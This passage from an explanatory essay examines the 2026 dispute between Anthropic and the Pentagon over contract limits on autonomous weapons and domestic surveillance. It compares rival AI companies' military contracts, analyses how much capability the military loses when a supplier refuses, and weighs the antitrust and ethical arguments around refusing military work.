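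Some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to say they were afraid or confused about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

The measures did not cripple the company. The government told Lin that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. She gave this little weight because these gains came after she had blocked the measures. By late September, Reuters was calling the company's initial public offering "highly anticipated", though Anthropic said the designation had damaged its reputation ahead of the sale. The Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, was small compared with the billions Anthropic feared losing. A smaller company that depended on defence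 contractors might not have survived the month before her injunction.

The Pentagon has mostly replaced Claude. In September, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Only the Pentagon can check that figure. If it is right, the Pentagon slightly missed the 180-day deadline, which passed at the start of September. Rival companies had already accepted the terms that Anthropic refused, but the figure doesn't show how much capability the military lost in the change.

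The government and Anthropic had not completely separated in the spring. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

For almost a year Anthropic had achieved outcome 2, because the military used Claude Gov under limits the company had set, but outsiders could not check whether the military respected them. The dispute replaced this with outcome 1, although Anthropic had not wanted to leave. No one has shown that the dispute prevented an autonomous weapon or a surveillance programme.

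### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws that limit them, but they did not elect Amodei. The argument is that a contractor should not be able to forbid a lawful use because its executives disagree with the policy.

The other part is about reliability in war. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, while Michael saw it as a demand for a role in operations. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic could either grant an exception or refuse it. An officer under missile attack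 would have good reason to dislike the arrangement.

But Anthropic could veto only the use of its own product, not the operation itself. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and the Pentagon soon used them. The Pentagon's objection applies better to a refusal by every capable supplier, which many campaigners would like, than to one company's contract terms.

Anthropic's case differs for each of its two limits. The limit on autonomous weapons rested mainly on a technical judgement that Claude would make too many mistakes. A manufacturer usually knows its product's weaknesses best, and a customer would be unwise to ignore its warning. But the Pentagon also tests models itself, and might reasonably accept a risk that Anthropic would not. Anthropic's argument also gets weaker as models improve.

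The limit on surveillance was about rights, and better models make that concern more serious. Agencies may already lawfully hold a great deal of information about Americans but lack the staff to study it. A model could read all of it and assemble a profile of each person. "All lawful uses" offers little protection if the law never anticipated this. Yet an AI company has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. It can refuse to help, as any business or citizen might, but its refusal does not protect anyone from an agency that uses another model.

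A civil-liberties answer to both sides is that Congress should set the limits. Several groups supported Anthropic in court, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which entered the Washington case with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). It is possible to defend a company's right to refuse and still not want the public's privacy to depend on its contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations and could have dropped the last two. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and courts or congressional committees could demand records that a supplier never sees.

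This answer also fits much of what the two sides said. If existing law is out of date, as Amodei argued, the obvious remedy is a new law. Hegseth argued that elected officials should decide, and those include members of Congress. Michael has suggested instead that the free market and talks with industry can deal with any harms. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic after it talked to the Pentagon for months and then declined to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

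Congress has been slow, though, and the Senate committee's draft rules on military AI may not become law. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national-security purposes. Until legislators act, the executive largely decides for itself what "lawful" allows, and a supplier's contract is one of the few other places to set a limit. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes setting limits by contract riskier for every supplier. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA warns that contractors now face more uncertainty about what could make them a supply-chain risk.

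## What rival companies signed, and what public backlash changed

While Anthropic fought the Pentagon, its rivals agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, though their contracts differ. OpenAI's has some binding limits, and the company strengthened one of them within days of a public backlash. Google signed looser terms two months later and met much less resistance.

### What is known about the contracts

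Elon Musk's xAI was the first to sign, according to a defence official cited in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. No complete contract is public, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses from its own.

Google signed on 27 April. It has not published its terms, but someone described them to The Information, a technology news site, and other outlets repeated the wording. At the start of May the Pentagon, now called the War Department, announced that eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were among the new signatories. An unnamed person described Nvidia's terms in a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon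 more control* (2026).

| | OpenAI | xAI | Google | Nvidia | Microsoft and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the terms are known | Clauses the company published, and redacted records | A defence official | Leaked wording | An unnamed source | The Pentagon's announcement |
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | "All lawful use" | "Any lawful government purpose" | Anything US law and the constitution allow | "Lawful operational use" |
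| Autonomous weapons | The model will not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Not public | It "should not" be used for them without appropriate human oversight | Allowed, including their development | Not public |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Not public | It "should not" be used for mass surveillance | Must respect existing legal rights | Not public |
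| Does the wording bind? | Yes, though much of it restates existing rules | Not public | Probably not | It seems to add nothing to the law | Not public |
| Who may change the safety filters? | OpenAI, by its own account | Not public | Google must help change them on request | Not public | Not public |
| Can the supplier refuse a lawful use? | Unclear | Not public | No | Apparently not | Not public |

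According to an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek, one company's contract calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The source did not name the company.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of government records that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Most concern the agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed in July 2025 to build prototypes. All four companies promised to brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy and join its simulated exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

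The companies therefore knew in general terms what the Pentagon wanted AI for, but that does not mean they knew how it used a particular model on a secret network. The records include only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's, and the government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The xAI and Google records contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified contracts, which may include one.

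### "Should not" and "shall not"

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives the fullest version of Google's main clause. The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes. The clause names mass surveillance at home and then autonomous weapons, and ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

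If a contract says that a customer "shall not" do something, doing it is a breach, and the supplier can end the agreement or seek whatever other remedy it provides. "Is not intended for" only describes the product's purpose, and "should not" expresses a preference. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, says that under Google's wording such uses would be unwelcome but not a breach, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Another clause leaves little room for doubt, because it says the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions.

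The sentence would have had other problems even with a stronger verb. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The sentence is also ambiguous about surveillance. If the oversight phrase applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance that a person supervises.

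Limits on military AI can be worded more precisely. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that would give operators at least a few seconds to think before approving an AI weapon's action, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Five seconds is short, but an investigator could check whether the operator had that long.

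OpenAI's clause on weapons says that the model "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can comply with the clause and still use the model in any such weapon that its own rules allow.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits later by changing its rules. The published text supports this only in part. The sentence about testing cites the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy by date, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. This could soon matter, because in June the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise that directive.

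### Who controls the safety filters

A company can also use technical means to limit what its customers do. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run separate software, called classifiers, that detects and blocks them. OpenAI calls its protections a "safety stack" and says it keeps full discretion over them. It also says that it will run its models for the Pentagon only on cloud servers, never on a device such as a drone, and that its security-cleared staff will be involved.

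On this basis OpenAI claims that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. The claim has some merit, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude. Keeping the model in the cloud would also keep it out of a drone that has to choose targets after an enemy has jammed its radio link. But a model on a server could still choose targets for weapons that remain connected.

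Google gave up this kind of control. Bullock told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard in its models that prevents the government from doing something lawful.

OpenAI's control might not survive a serious disagreement either. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, asks which part of the contract would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that "all lawful purposes" allows. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memorandum suggests the Pentagon's answer. In it, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told his staff he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If he is right, OpenAI's control depends on staying ahead of its competitors as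 well as on its contract.

The Pentagon had asked for a more compliant model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told the outlet that the document was the signed version, took that back within hours, and later said it was not final. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check because the government blacked out the matching section of the February contract.

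The February contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run wars. OpenAI presents their involvement as a safeguard, and they may notice misuse that the company would otherwise miss. But their job under the contract is to help the military use the system, which makes it harder for them to also act as inspectors.

### The backlash against OpenAI

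OpenAI announced its agreement hours after Hegseth had said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so critics accused him of undercutting a competitor at the worst moment. OpenAI replied that it had been trying to calm the dispute, had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms, and opposed the designation.

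Customers reacted over the weekend, according to data from the app-research firm Sensor Tower that Lee (2026) published in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the day before. Its US downloads fell by 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Claude became the most popular free choice for people who wanted to leave. It rose to the top of Apple's US app chart, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

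These figures make the boycott look bigger than it was. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but part of that was probably the usual weekend dip, because there were only about 2% fewer than on the previous Saturday. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The organisers' count is less reliable. The QuitGPT campaign began in early February, before the Pentagon agreement, and Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reported its early claims. By March the campaign claimed more than 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That total included people who had only shared news of the boycott, and was still less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

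Most paying ChatGPT customers stayed. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, followed about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later roughly 80% still were, although the method misses some cancellations. The departures can't all be attributed to the boycott, because some people cancel subscriptions in any half-year and ChatGPT had already been losing market share for other reasons. It fell from 69.1% to 45.3% of the US market for AI apps in the year before the boycott, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*.

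OpenAI's staff were unhappy too. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it" in a post that nearly 500,000 people viewed (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). At least one senior employee resigned.

Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, and asked to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the agreement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He then posted the message publicly, along with new contract wording.

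Tillipman attributes the change to the public backlash, including the staff letter and the boycott. The effects of the two are hard to separate. The lost users were too few to damage OpenAI's business much, at least so soon, but Altman could not have known on the Monday how long the losses would continue. He addressed his apology to his employees first, which suggests he was worried about them as well.

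### What the new clauses changed

The first version of the contract restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left the Pentagon free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under a second clause, this includes deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought.

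A Pentagon analyst could buy phone-location records and ask a model which Americans attended a protest. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US law lets government agencies buy such data and does not currently stop them from analysing it with AI. OpenAI's revised contract appears to forbid this use. Here the backlash led to a limit that the law did not impose, and Bullock called the new wording a significant improvement.

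Tillipman is more doubtful. The main clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which may mean that it prohibits only what the Pentagon thinks those laws prohibit. The word "intentionally" could also exclude information about Americans that a model finds while doing something else. The objection to "intentionally" seems stronger. The Pentagon would struggle to argue that the contract allows deliberate tracking with bought data, because the second clause specifically mentions it. It could much more easily argue that a profile of an American was a by-product of foreign intelligence work.

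Enforcement is a bigger problem. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the breach, and by then the surveillance would have happened. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of agreement in which a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI's may be the same, since its February contract amends a prototype agreement from the same programme. Even leaving might be difficult. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the Iran campaign, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

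OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This could be an important restriction, but neither of the two new clauses OpenAI published contains it.

The campaign achieved outcome 2 for surveillance, in a form that outsiders can't verify. Nothing changed on autonomous weapons, so it achieved none of the five outcomes there.

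The Pentagon gave OpenAI this wording in three days, after Anthropic had reportedly failed for months to get similar guarantees. Tillipman's explanation is that Anthropic wanted limits it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI's wording left the government to interpret them. This is more convincing than the account of a Pentagon official, who told Axios that Anthropic had "personal vendettas" and did not want a reasonable discussion. The Pentagon's urgent need for a replacement for Claude that weekend also gave OpenAI some bargaining power.

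### Why Google met less resistance

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risks, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, and that he was disappointed it had not caused the same debate. Bullock agreed that Google's was more permissive, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that the unpublished parts might undermine its assurances.

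Timing probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI signed on the day the government punished Anthropic, so the public could compare a company that had refused with one that had accepted. By late April, Google was the third company to accept similar terms. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to hope "people have moved on and this is the new normal".

OpenAI also gave its critics more to criticize by publishing clauses from its contract, and Altman tried to answer thousands of questions about them on X. Within days, people had noticed that the contract did not cover bought data, and OpenAI could fix it. Google published no clauses and did not announce its agreement to its staff. This is a bad incentive, because OpenAI suffered more than Google for disclosing more of its contract.

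Customers may have found Google harder to punish as well. People can quickly delete the app for ChatGPT, OpenAI's best-known product, but Gemini is built into Google's search engine, phones and office software. During the backlash against OpenAI, Gemini's US downloads rose by 9%, according to Lee. Nvidia, which reportedly agreed that the Pentagon could use its technology to develop autonomous weapons, sells mostly to other businesses, so few consumers have anything to cancel.

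Two cases are not enough to say how long public pressure usually lasts. Pressure on OpenAI was most useful for about three days, while the story was new and the company could still reopen its contract. Two months later, public pressure was too weak to get comparable terms from Google. It also peaked long before the uses that people feared. At the start of May, OpenAI's models were still not running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

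## How much a refusal takes away from the military

The military's loss from a refusal depends mainly on how long it goes without a replacement and how good the replacement is. Even a willing supplier's product takes time to install, as the wait for OpenAI's models shows, and it may turn out worse than the one it replaces.

### A simple model

Suppose a supplier provides capability q each month, in any unit that suits the job, such as hours of drone footage analysed, and then refuses to continue. The military needs d months to install a substitute, which recovers a fraction r of what the refuser supplied. Over T months the military loses

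q[d + (1 − r)(T − d)]

The military has nothing for d months. For the remaining T − d months it has the substitute, which falls short by 1 − r each month.

If a military needs six months to replace a supplier that refuses, and the substitute is 90% as good, then over three years it loses 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 9 months' worth of capability, or 25%. If the replacement takes only three months and is 98% as good, the loss is 3 + 0.02 × 33, or about 3.7 months' worth, which is roughly 10%. These inputs are illustrative.

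The formula assumes that the military has no substitute during the gap. In practice, a customer can often keep using the old product until the new one is ready, in which case it loses only the difference in quality.

| Replacement time | Quality of substitute | Lost over 36 months with nothing in the gap | Lost if the old product stays in use during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90% | 9 months' worth (25%) | 3 months' worth (8%) |
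| 3 months | 98% | 3.7 months' worth (10%) | 0.7 months' worth (2%) |

The share lost also depends on the length of the period. Over many years it approaches 1 − r, so the initial delay hardly matters. In a war shorter than d, the military would lose the whole capability unless it could keep using the old product.

The formula leaves out the money and staff time needed to switch. It also measures capability, not harm. A worse targeting system might lead to fewer strikes, or to the same number of strikes with more mistakes.

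### Maven after Google

Google kept working on Project Maven until its contract ended in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months' notice to find other suppliers. By the end of 2019, press reports named Palantir as the company that had taken over the work.

The programme then grew far beyond analysing drone footage. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. A year later, when the system had more than 20,000 users, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

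This growth shows that Google's exit didn't stop Maven, but not whether it slowed Maven down. Determining that would require the Pentagon's schedule from 2018 and some idea of what Google's engineers would have built had they stayed. The notice period must have covered at least part of any gap in the work.

On the generous assumption that Maven stood idle for a full year after Google left and then found a perfect substitute, the formula gives a loss of one-eighth over eight years. But it may understate the effect on a growing programme, because a year lost early can push everything later back by a year. In that case, US forces would have entered the 2026 war with Iran with the system they would otherwise have had in 2025. No published evidence suggests a delay close to that long, and the scale of the system's use in that war makes a large delay hard to believe.

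### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon already had potential substitutes for Claude. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all held Pentagon AI contracts since the previous summer, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). But two weeks before the break, a senior official conceded that there would "have to be an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

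The Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It gave the models to 25 "power users" to see which they preferred, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The tests continued through the spring.

Installing replacements was slower. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran. Claude stayed in the Maven Smart System in the meantime, according to McNamee's summary of Washington Post reporting. The Marine Corps moved faster. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI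 LLMs as part of Maven* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reported that a Marine colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

By 10 September, Emil Michael had said that all the Maven work moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Together with Stanley's estimate, this suggests that Maven switched about two to five months after the designation. The rest of the classified work took more than six months. But in the sense that matters, d is close to zero for most of this work, because the military kept using Claude until it had a replacement.

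The quality of the substitutes is harder to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. If he is right, r is above 1 and the military gained from the change. But Michael led the negotiations that failed, so he is not a neutral witness. He was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the users had known. A fair comparison would use the version Anthropic would have been supplying by September, which they probably never saw.

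The dispute may also have made the next refusal less disruptive to the military. Michael told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic, and the Pentagon now wants several. A customer with three models already installed can lose one and carry on the same day. Smaller companies also benefited. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April, generals and investors were calling defence AI start-ups they had previously overlooked.

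Anthropic's rivals more than make up for its refusal of two uses, because their known terms are mostly looser. The military may therefore have lost a little of the translation and analysis that Anthropic was willing to provide, while gaining more freedom in the areas where Anthropic wanted restraint.

### If every maker of closed models refused

A joint refusal would be a much more serious loss than a single company's refusal, because the Pentagon could not switch to another company. It would probably have to use open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed ones.

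The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, similar to the gap in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, even unintentionally, so the private figure may be closer to what a military user would notice. Both estimates include Chinese models, which the Pentagon would be reluctant to trust with secret work, and the models it would accept might be further behind. A lag of about six months is a reasonable guess.

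A military six months behind would still have a model at all times, roughly the one it could have had half a year earlier. How much the delay matters depends on the job. If six months of progress adds a tenth to a model's usefulness, r is about 0.9. It may be nearer 1 for sorting reports by urgency, and much lower for finding flaws in an enemy's software, where each new generation can do things the last one couldn't.

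The benchmark lag doesn't measure most of the work of putting a model into service. Someone has to host the model on servers cleared for secret data, test its security, connect it to military databases and fix it when it fails. ChatGPT needed months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it even for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). A downloaded model comes with none of this work done and without engineers like those OpenAI provides.

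One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the models less than the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but a difference that large would far outweigh a six-month lag between models.

Palantir or a start-up could supply much of the engineering. Hosting might be harder to replace, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft make closed models and provide much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. If their refusal covered servers as well as models, the military would have far fewer alternatives. The lag would also grow if companies stopped releasing new open-weight models, though the Pentagon could keep any version it had already downloaded.

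### The antitrust obstacle

On 27 February, two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The companies' executives might have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to refuse.

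American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company may decide on its own not to sell to the Pentagon, even if its competitors decide the same. But companies that agree with each other to refuse risk breaking the law, and a court can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, without a signed document.

A chief executive who said publicly "we will refuse if the others do" would be inviting competitors to agree, and a regulator or a customer could use the remark as evidence in court.

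Good motives might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they jointly refuse military work. In 1983 lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants at public expense jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would protect their clients' rights, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* that the boycott was illegal. AI companies refusing on moral grounds would have a better case because they could argue that they were not seeking more pay, but they would still have to make that case in court.

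Congress could exempt such a refusal from antitrust law, but that seems unlikely because the companies would be asking the government they were refusing to supply.

Employees probably have more freedom than executives here. They can ask their own employer to refuse, and employees at other companies can do the same, without any agreement between the companies. So it matters how many employees would act.

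### How many AI workers would refuse

The best-known surveys predate ChatGPT, and all had low response rates. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted in autumn 2019, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed them working on military logistics algorithms. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

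Engineers in industry were more relaxed about Pentagon work in general. Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Only 160 (4%) replied. Respondents were asked whether they felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative.

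The engineers' answers depended heavily on what the project was for. Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of five imaginary contracts and asked how willing they would be to work on it. Of the 21 who read about predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. These groups were tiny, and the 42% was only eight engineers. The difference between humanitarian and battlefield work is more reliable than either percentage, because it also held when the researchers combined the US projects with similar ones involving allies.

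A larger RAND survey from 2021 drew 1,178 responses, mostly from software engineers, with a response rate of 1.1%. According to a comparison by CSET, most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Many also had concerns about AI that recommends lethal force and leaves the decision to a human, as targeting software now does. Engineers who said they were uncomfortable may still do the work.

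People also seem much more willing to avoid a project than to resign over it. In the CSET survey, avoiding the work was the most common response to the battlefield contracts, while resignation was among the rarest. At Google, far more staff signed letters than resigned in both 2018 and 2026. Neither of the contracts they opposed was openly for autonomous weapons, so this does not prove that the 31% in the 2019 survey were bluffing.

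Many engineers might never face the choice of whether to refuse military work, because they don't know who their work is for. Only 17% of those who answered CSET's question about funding said they always knew who was paying for their projects. With a general-purpose model, even an engineer who knows who funds the work may not know who will use it.

Even if the surveys are roughly right, refusal on this scale would not leave a military project without staff. A company can build a battlefield system with the 42% who are willing, provided they have the necessary skills. Reluctance would matter more if it extended to the few people who are hard to replace, but none of these surveys shows whether it does.

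### "Someone else will do it"

Engineers and executives who take military contracts often say that a refusal would be pointless. Set out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. If an engineer or company refuses the work, someone else will do it.
2. The replacement will do it about as soon and about as well.
3. The refusal will therefore make no difference to what the military can do.
4. There is no good reason to refuse work if refusing makes no difference.

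The evidence supports the claim that if one company refuses military work, another will do it. Palantir took over from Google, and OpenAI, xAI and Google were all available when Anthropic refused. The claim that replacement is quick is weaker. Claude's replacements took months to install, and the military avoided a gap only because it could keep using Claude. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off in the first week of the Iran campaign, the delay would have mattered a great deal. A delay also matters more if something else may change in the meantime, such as Congress voting on rules for military AI.

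A refusal can do harm if a careless supplier replaces a careful one. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs a job and is offered one researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, a keener rival will take it and push the research faster. Anthropic's position resembled George's, since its competitors accepted looser terms. But staying helps only if the careful supplier can influence what the customer does. The Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic give up its remaining contractual limits, so if the company had stayed, it would have kept little more than a chance to give advice.

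A refusal can also change what others do, so the argument that another company would sign anyway is wrong to treat their decisions as fixed. The day before Anthropic's deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would seek the same two limits, according to Fortune (2026), citing Axios. OpenAI signed the next day on weaker terms, but the comparison with Anthropic helped to produce a backlash that led to a better surveillance clause. Without Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI's contract might not have had such a clause at all. The argument also becomes circular when several companies use it. If Google signs because OpenAI has signed, and OpenAI signed because xAI would have, each company is using another's willingness to sign as an excuse for its own.

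A company deciding whether to follow Anthropic's example also has to consider how the government responded, which may influence it more than the example does. In October, 17 former US officials from both parties asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic. They warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's report for DefenseScoop.

The last step, that there is no reason to refuse if refusing makes no difference, is the weakest. It would excuse almost anything that enough other people were willing to do. Williams thought George could have good reason to decline even though the research would go faster without him, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A common reply is that George would be keeping his own conscience clear at other people's expense. That reply has some force when refusing makes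 things worse, as it does in George's case, but much less when the replacement would do the work about equally well.

A person's complicity also depends on how directly they contribute. An engineer who tunes software to propose targets knows what the work is for. One who helps Gemini read long documents makes a small contribution to thousands of uses, most of them harmless, and could reasonably decide to stay. Even if d were zero and r were 1, either engineer could have a moral reason to leave, but neither could expect leaving to reduce how much AI the military has.

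## Why states and companies proceed: rivalry, war and money

An armed force that loses a supplier looks for another because it still wants the software. Governments have seen AI used in three wars, expect their rivals to use it, and are offering a great deal of money for it. Ethical pressure has to outweigh all of this and, for a company, the risk of angering its own government as well.

### The American programme

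Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, which ordered "any lawful use" terms, is also the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), and most of it is about speed. Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend). He launched seven projects with monthly progress reports. One develops ways of fighting with and against AI. Another builds AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

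Several of the orders would weaken a supplier's bargaining power. Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also wants systems whose parts the military can swap without the main contractor's help. If officials manage this, replacing a supplier that refuses could take weeks instead of the months it took to replace Claude. Hegseth also set up a board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. That might include the reviews in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is policy rather than law, though Hegseth did not mention the directive.

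The money was to follow in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) describes the request for drones. Two other DefenseScoop articles report that the Pentagon also wants its own AI data centres (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*) and more users for Palantir's targeting system (*DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*).

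| What the Pentagon asked for | Fiscal 2027 request | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, drones and logistics under attack | $53.6 billion | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and integrates drones | Up to $54.6 billion | $225.9 million received in 2026 |
| Government-owned AI data centres and supercomputers | $29.5 billion | A new initiative |
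| Wider access to the Maven Smart System | More than $1.5 billion | A contract ceiling of about $1.3 billion in 2025 |

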